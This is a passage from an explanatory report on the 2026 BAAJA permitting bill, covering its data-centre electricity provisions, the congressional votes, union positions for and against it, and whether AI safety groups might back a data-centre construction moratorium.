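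Only part of the BAAJA bill deals with data centres, but Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*, calls it "very much a data center bill" because electricity is the main obstacle to opening more of them. In return, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, federal regulators must require large data centres to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, and utilities must report sales to data centres separately. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, said the companies could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. The bill also offers local governments technical advice on data centres.

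In *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), 185 organisations argued that the rules on transmission costs would still leave the public paying for other parts of the electricity system, and for water supplies and pollution. They also objected that gas plants built for a data centre could sell spare power to the grid, which would keep the plants profitable and make them harder to close.

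The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 46 Democrats in favour. President Trump has promised to sign it. Blum notes that any version would have been less likely to pass once Democrats controlled the House. That helps explain why supporters hurried and why some opponents asked Congress to start again in the new year.

The unions' own letters and statements give these reasons for their positions.

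| Union | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Laborers (LIUNA) | For | Faster and more certain approvals; union jobs at good wages; apprenticeships |
| Boilermakers | For | More gas, nuclear and industrial projects; limits on lawsuits |
| Dockworkers (ILWU) | Against | Weaker environmental review; less public say; data centres on public land |
| Flight attendants (AFA-CWA) | Against | Companies could override communities; voters distrust AI companies |
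| National Nurses United | Against, in the 185-group letter | More data centres and gas plants; harm to public health |

McIntosh also lists NABTU, the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters, the Iron Workers, the plumbers and the electricians among the supporters, and the National Education Association, the largest teachers' union, among the opponents. The electricians had still not endorsed the bill in early October, when Heatmap News noted that they tend to side with utilities. Friends of the Earth's *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026) adds the union of federal government employees to the opponents.

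Some of these unions campaigned as well as signing statements. On the day of the House vote, the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers gave members a script for phoning their representatives and a message to post online (*Permitting Reform Vote Is TODAY*, 2026). The next day, the union celebrated the bill's passage as a source of "good-paying jobs" (*Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026).

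Union positions on the bill are less direct evidence of labour's views on AI than they appear. LIUNA (2026) and the Boilermakers supported it without mentioning AI or data centres. ILWU (2026), which opposed it, objected to data centres because of rivers, water supplies and energy costs, not because AI might replace dockworkers. It also complained that courts could no longer halt a project solely because an agency had broken environmental review rules, as long as the agency was correcting the mistake.

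Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union came closest to opposing the AI industry itself. In a letter reproduced in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), she said that voters had rejected a system in which technology and fossil-fuel executives write the agenda. But she supported some permit reform and wanted communities to negotiate a share of the benefits. Johnson, a climate writer who opposed the bill, argued that more data centres threaten millions of jobs, and possibly tens of millions, an argument the unions had not made.

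The AFL-CIO's support for the bill is in tension with Shuler's warning in April about a reckless race. The decision is easier to understand given that the federation has to keep its construction unions, especially as the bill also helps wind farms and power lines. But the federation had spent 2025 defending states' power to regulate AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the new bill overrides some of the few powers that states, tribes and local governments have over technology companies.

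### Why safety groups might slow computing power or leave it alone

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of AI companies. Its main objections concerned public money, local control and electricity costs. Safety groups could oppose the bill for a different reason, their worry about losing control of AI.

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which governments can control more easily than most things a developer needs. A government can see a data centre and refuse it a permit, but it cannot easily stop researchers from thinking of better training methods. A shortage of data centres would give PauseAI part of the halt it wants even if Congress never passed a law about AI models.

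The case for a construction moratorium is much weaker for a group such as Encode, which lobbies for safety plans and incident reports. A moratorium would block data centres meant for online banking as well as those meant for training frontier models, and it would not require anyone to test a model for danger. Developers could devote more of their existing computers to training, or build in another country. The building trades already raise the risk of construction moving abroad when they repeat the companies' argument that America is in a race with China. A moratorium could still help, but only if legislators used the delay to write safety rules.

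Safety groups would also lose allies by backing a moratorium. California's District Council of Iron Workers supported both SB 1047 and SB 53. Neither bill threatened its members' work on data centres, because testing models does not stop a developer from hiring ironworkers. A safety group that joined Sanders's campaign might gain the support of Turner's office workers, but it would be asking the ironworkers to give up wages from data-centre work.
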